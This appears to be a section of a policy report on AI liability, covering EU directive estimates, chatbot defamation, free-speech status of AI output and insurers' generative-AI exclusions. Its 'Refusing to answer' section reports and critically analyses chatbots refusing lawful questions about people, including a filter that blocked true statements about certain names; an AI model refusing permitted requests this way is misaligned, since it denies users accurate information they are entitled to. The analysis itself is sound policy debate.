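Studies of medical technology suggest that liability can discourage or encourage innovation. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examined a sharp rise in liability risk for American suppliers of the polymers used in medical implants. Innovation in implants fell considerably, although the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. A supplier of a general language model might likewise refuse to serve a small maker of medical chatbots if the added risk outweighed the revenue.

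Their earlier *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by contrast, found that inventors patented fewer medical devices when American states limited the liability of healthcare providers. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, which gives inventors a reason to develop it. By that reasoning, hospitals liable for a chatbot's dosing errors would look for a more accurate chatbot. Neither study measured the accuracy of AI, but together they suggest that more liability does not always reduce innovation.

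The European Commission cited a representative 2020 survey when it proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. Among European companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability as an obstacle, more than named any other external obstacle. This is good evidence that liability worried potential AI customers before ChatGPT existed, but it does not establish that they wanted manufacturers to be less liable. A hospital that fears paying for an AI system's mistakes might be more willing to buy one if the manufacturer had to pay instead.

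The European Commission also expected its draft to add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) calculated this as 5% of the part of the market that unclear and differing national liability rules would affect. That implies the affected part was worth roughly €10 billion to €22 billion.

The 5% is the weakest part of the estimate. It came from a study of six uses of AI, which predicted how much cross-border trade would grow if the EU eased the burden of proof and also harmonised strict liability for certain systems. The Commission applied the figure to easier proof alone, reasoning that this would still bring the main benefits of legal certainty, fewer national differences and more consumer trust. But in the public consultation, 49 of 85 business respondents did not accept that leaving liability rules unchanged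 would damage trust in AI or its uptake, while 23 did.

The European Commission expected modest costs. Claimants would save about €2,000 per case, mostly on technical experts, while companies would spend an extra €200 to €1,600 on their defence. Liability premiums for AI risks would rise by 15%. The Commission made its most detailed calculation for robot vacuum cleaners, predicting a total gain of €30 million to €54 million.

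These estimates therefore give a reason to think that a common EU rule making it easier for claimants to prove their case might help the market. They don't predict the effect of presuming fault, because the draft generally left claimants to prove it. They also don't show that withdrawing the draft cost Europe €500 million, because nobody measured what happened to the market afterwards.

### Refusing to answer

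The cheapest way to prevent false statements about people may be to make the chatbot refuse to discuss those people. If blocking every question about private individuals prevented all 100 accusations and cost the company €100,000 a year in lost subscriptions, it would be cheaper than the source requirement under either a presumption of fault or strict liability. But users might lose accurate information worth far more than €100,000 to them, and the company has no reason to count that loss unless they cancel.

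The main free-speech objection to stricter liability is that it gives an AI company a reason to suppress true statements as well as false ones. The company pays for the harm its system's false statements do but earns only part of the benefit of the true ones. A business owner might be unable to learn that an accountant had been convicted of fraud, and a journalist might get no answer about a politician's well-documented trial.

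There is some evidence that companies block lawful speech to avoid liability. In *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), Benj Edwards of Ars Technica described a filter that stopped ChatGPT when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The filter also stopped true statements about them and about anyone who shared their names. For a time it also blocked the name David Mayer, which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake.

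A handful of blocked names is weak evidence of how often chatbots refuse lawful questions about people. OpenAI introduced these blocks without any presumption of fault, so they do not show how many more a presumption would cause. OpenAI says its blocks are now narrower, and its comparison of two small models suggests that a model can decline far more often without losing many correct answers. But the test used general factual questions, and a model might behave differently when asked about a private person's past.

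Supporters of liability can reply that nobody has a defamation claim over a true statement. A company that finds a reliable source for a conviction can report the conviction, and a chatbot that refuses too much will lose users to competitors. This reply is stronger for well-documented facts than for uncertain ones. If a local newspaper reports a conviction but the court's records are closed, the company may leave out a true statement because it might be unable to prove it.

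A narrow rule would reduce the effect on lawful speech. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, argue that companies that develop image and video generators should be liable for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people). They reason that these companies profit from the technology and are best placed to add safeguards, while the users who make deepfakes are hard to identify and usually can't pay. But they accept that product liability law may not extend to political deepfakes, partly because of American protections for political speech. A legislature could draw a similar line for text by presuming fault only when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a private individual. That rule would cover the accountant's case but not most discussion of politicians.

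### Is AI output protected expression?

The US Constitution may prevent a legislature from adopting even a narrow presumption. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not hold publishers liable without fault for defaming private people. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), it required a private claimant to prove that a newspaper's statements on a matter of public concern were false. The Court accepted that some people with good claims would lose for lack of proof, but it thought that requiring newspapers to prove truth would deter them from publishing true statements. The same concern now arises over chatbots.

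If these rulings apply to AI, they bar strict liability for defamation on matters of public concern and make a presumption of fault hard to defend. The accountant therefore has another reason to argue that her supposed conviction is a private matter.

Whether the rulings apply depends on whether AI output counts as protected expression. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson lean towards protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that a program has no rights of its own, but its creators may have a right to speak through it, and its users have rights to receive information and to use the program in their own speech. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a company does not communicate any particular message by building a model that can generate almost any text, so the output is not the company's speech.

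Courts have not settled how far free-speech protections cover AI output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the federal judge said in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Munich court allowed Google to invoke freedom of expression but gave it little weight.

The argument from users' rights is the hardest for supporters of presumed liability to answer. Even if Salib is right about companies, users lose something when they can't get a true answer. But the business owner gained nothing from an invented conviction, so his right to information supports requiring companies to check such claims, as long as they don't respond by refusing to answer.

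### Insurers and small manufacturers

A company can plan for uncertain liability if an insurer will cover it for a known premium. In 2022, insurers told the European Commission that existing general liability policies could largely cover AI risks. That is becoming less true in the United States, where insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI since January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of these clauses. They matter for false statements by AI because they can exclude "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes libel.

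| Clause | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI | Claim over the medicine | Accountant's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury | Unaffected | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | Excluded | Unaffected |

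Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. That figure does not measure how many companies have lost cover, because insurers can get a clause approved before they use it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

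Replacement cover is limited. Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offers a product that replaces what the exclusions remove. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and several start-ups that sell separate AI policies. According to CSIS, such policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would easily cover the accountant's claim, but perhaps not thousands of claims over the same error.

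Even large manufacturers cannot insure everything. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Insurance did not pay for all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, but the company could pay the rest itself, which a small company usually cannot do.

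If an uninsured start-up with €500,000 sells a medical chatbot and a court awards an injured user €2 million, the start-up closes and the user receives at most a quarter of the award. The threat of a larger award would not make the start-up more careful, because it cannot lose more than it has. It may also struggle to find customers, since businesses routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they are insured. Some suppliers promise to cover a customer's losses, but the law firm Honigman warns that these suppliers may have no insurance to fund the promise, and that the customer's own policy may not cover the losses either.

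This retreat began under American rules that mostly require proof of fault, so a presumption of fault did not cause it. CSIS attributes it mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use, how the customers control those models, or whether the controls exist. The impact assessments and monitoring records in the 2023 proposal could supply some of that information. The insurer Beazley already asks structured questions about AI governance before it offers cover.

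A presumption does not necessarily raise the total that insurers pay, either. In the example of the source requirement, the company paid €250,000 in damages when claimants had to prove fault, but €100,000 under the presumption, because it had adopted the safeguard. Under strict liability it paid €400,000. An insured company would adopt the safeguard only if its premium depended on using it, so the insurer would have to check that it did.

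A legislature could require manufacturers to carry insurance, as the European Commission considered doing alongside strict liability. That would protect a patient harmed by a start-up's chatbot if the start-up failed. But if the requirement took effect before small manufacturers could get affordable insurance, it would force them out of the market and leave medical chatbots to the largest companies.
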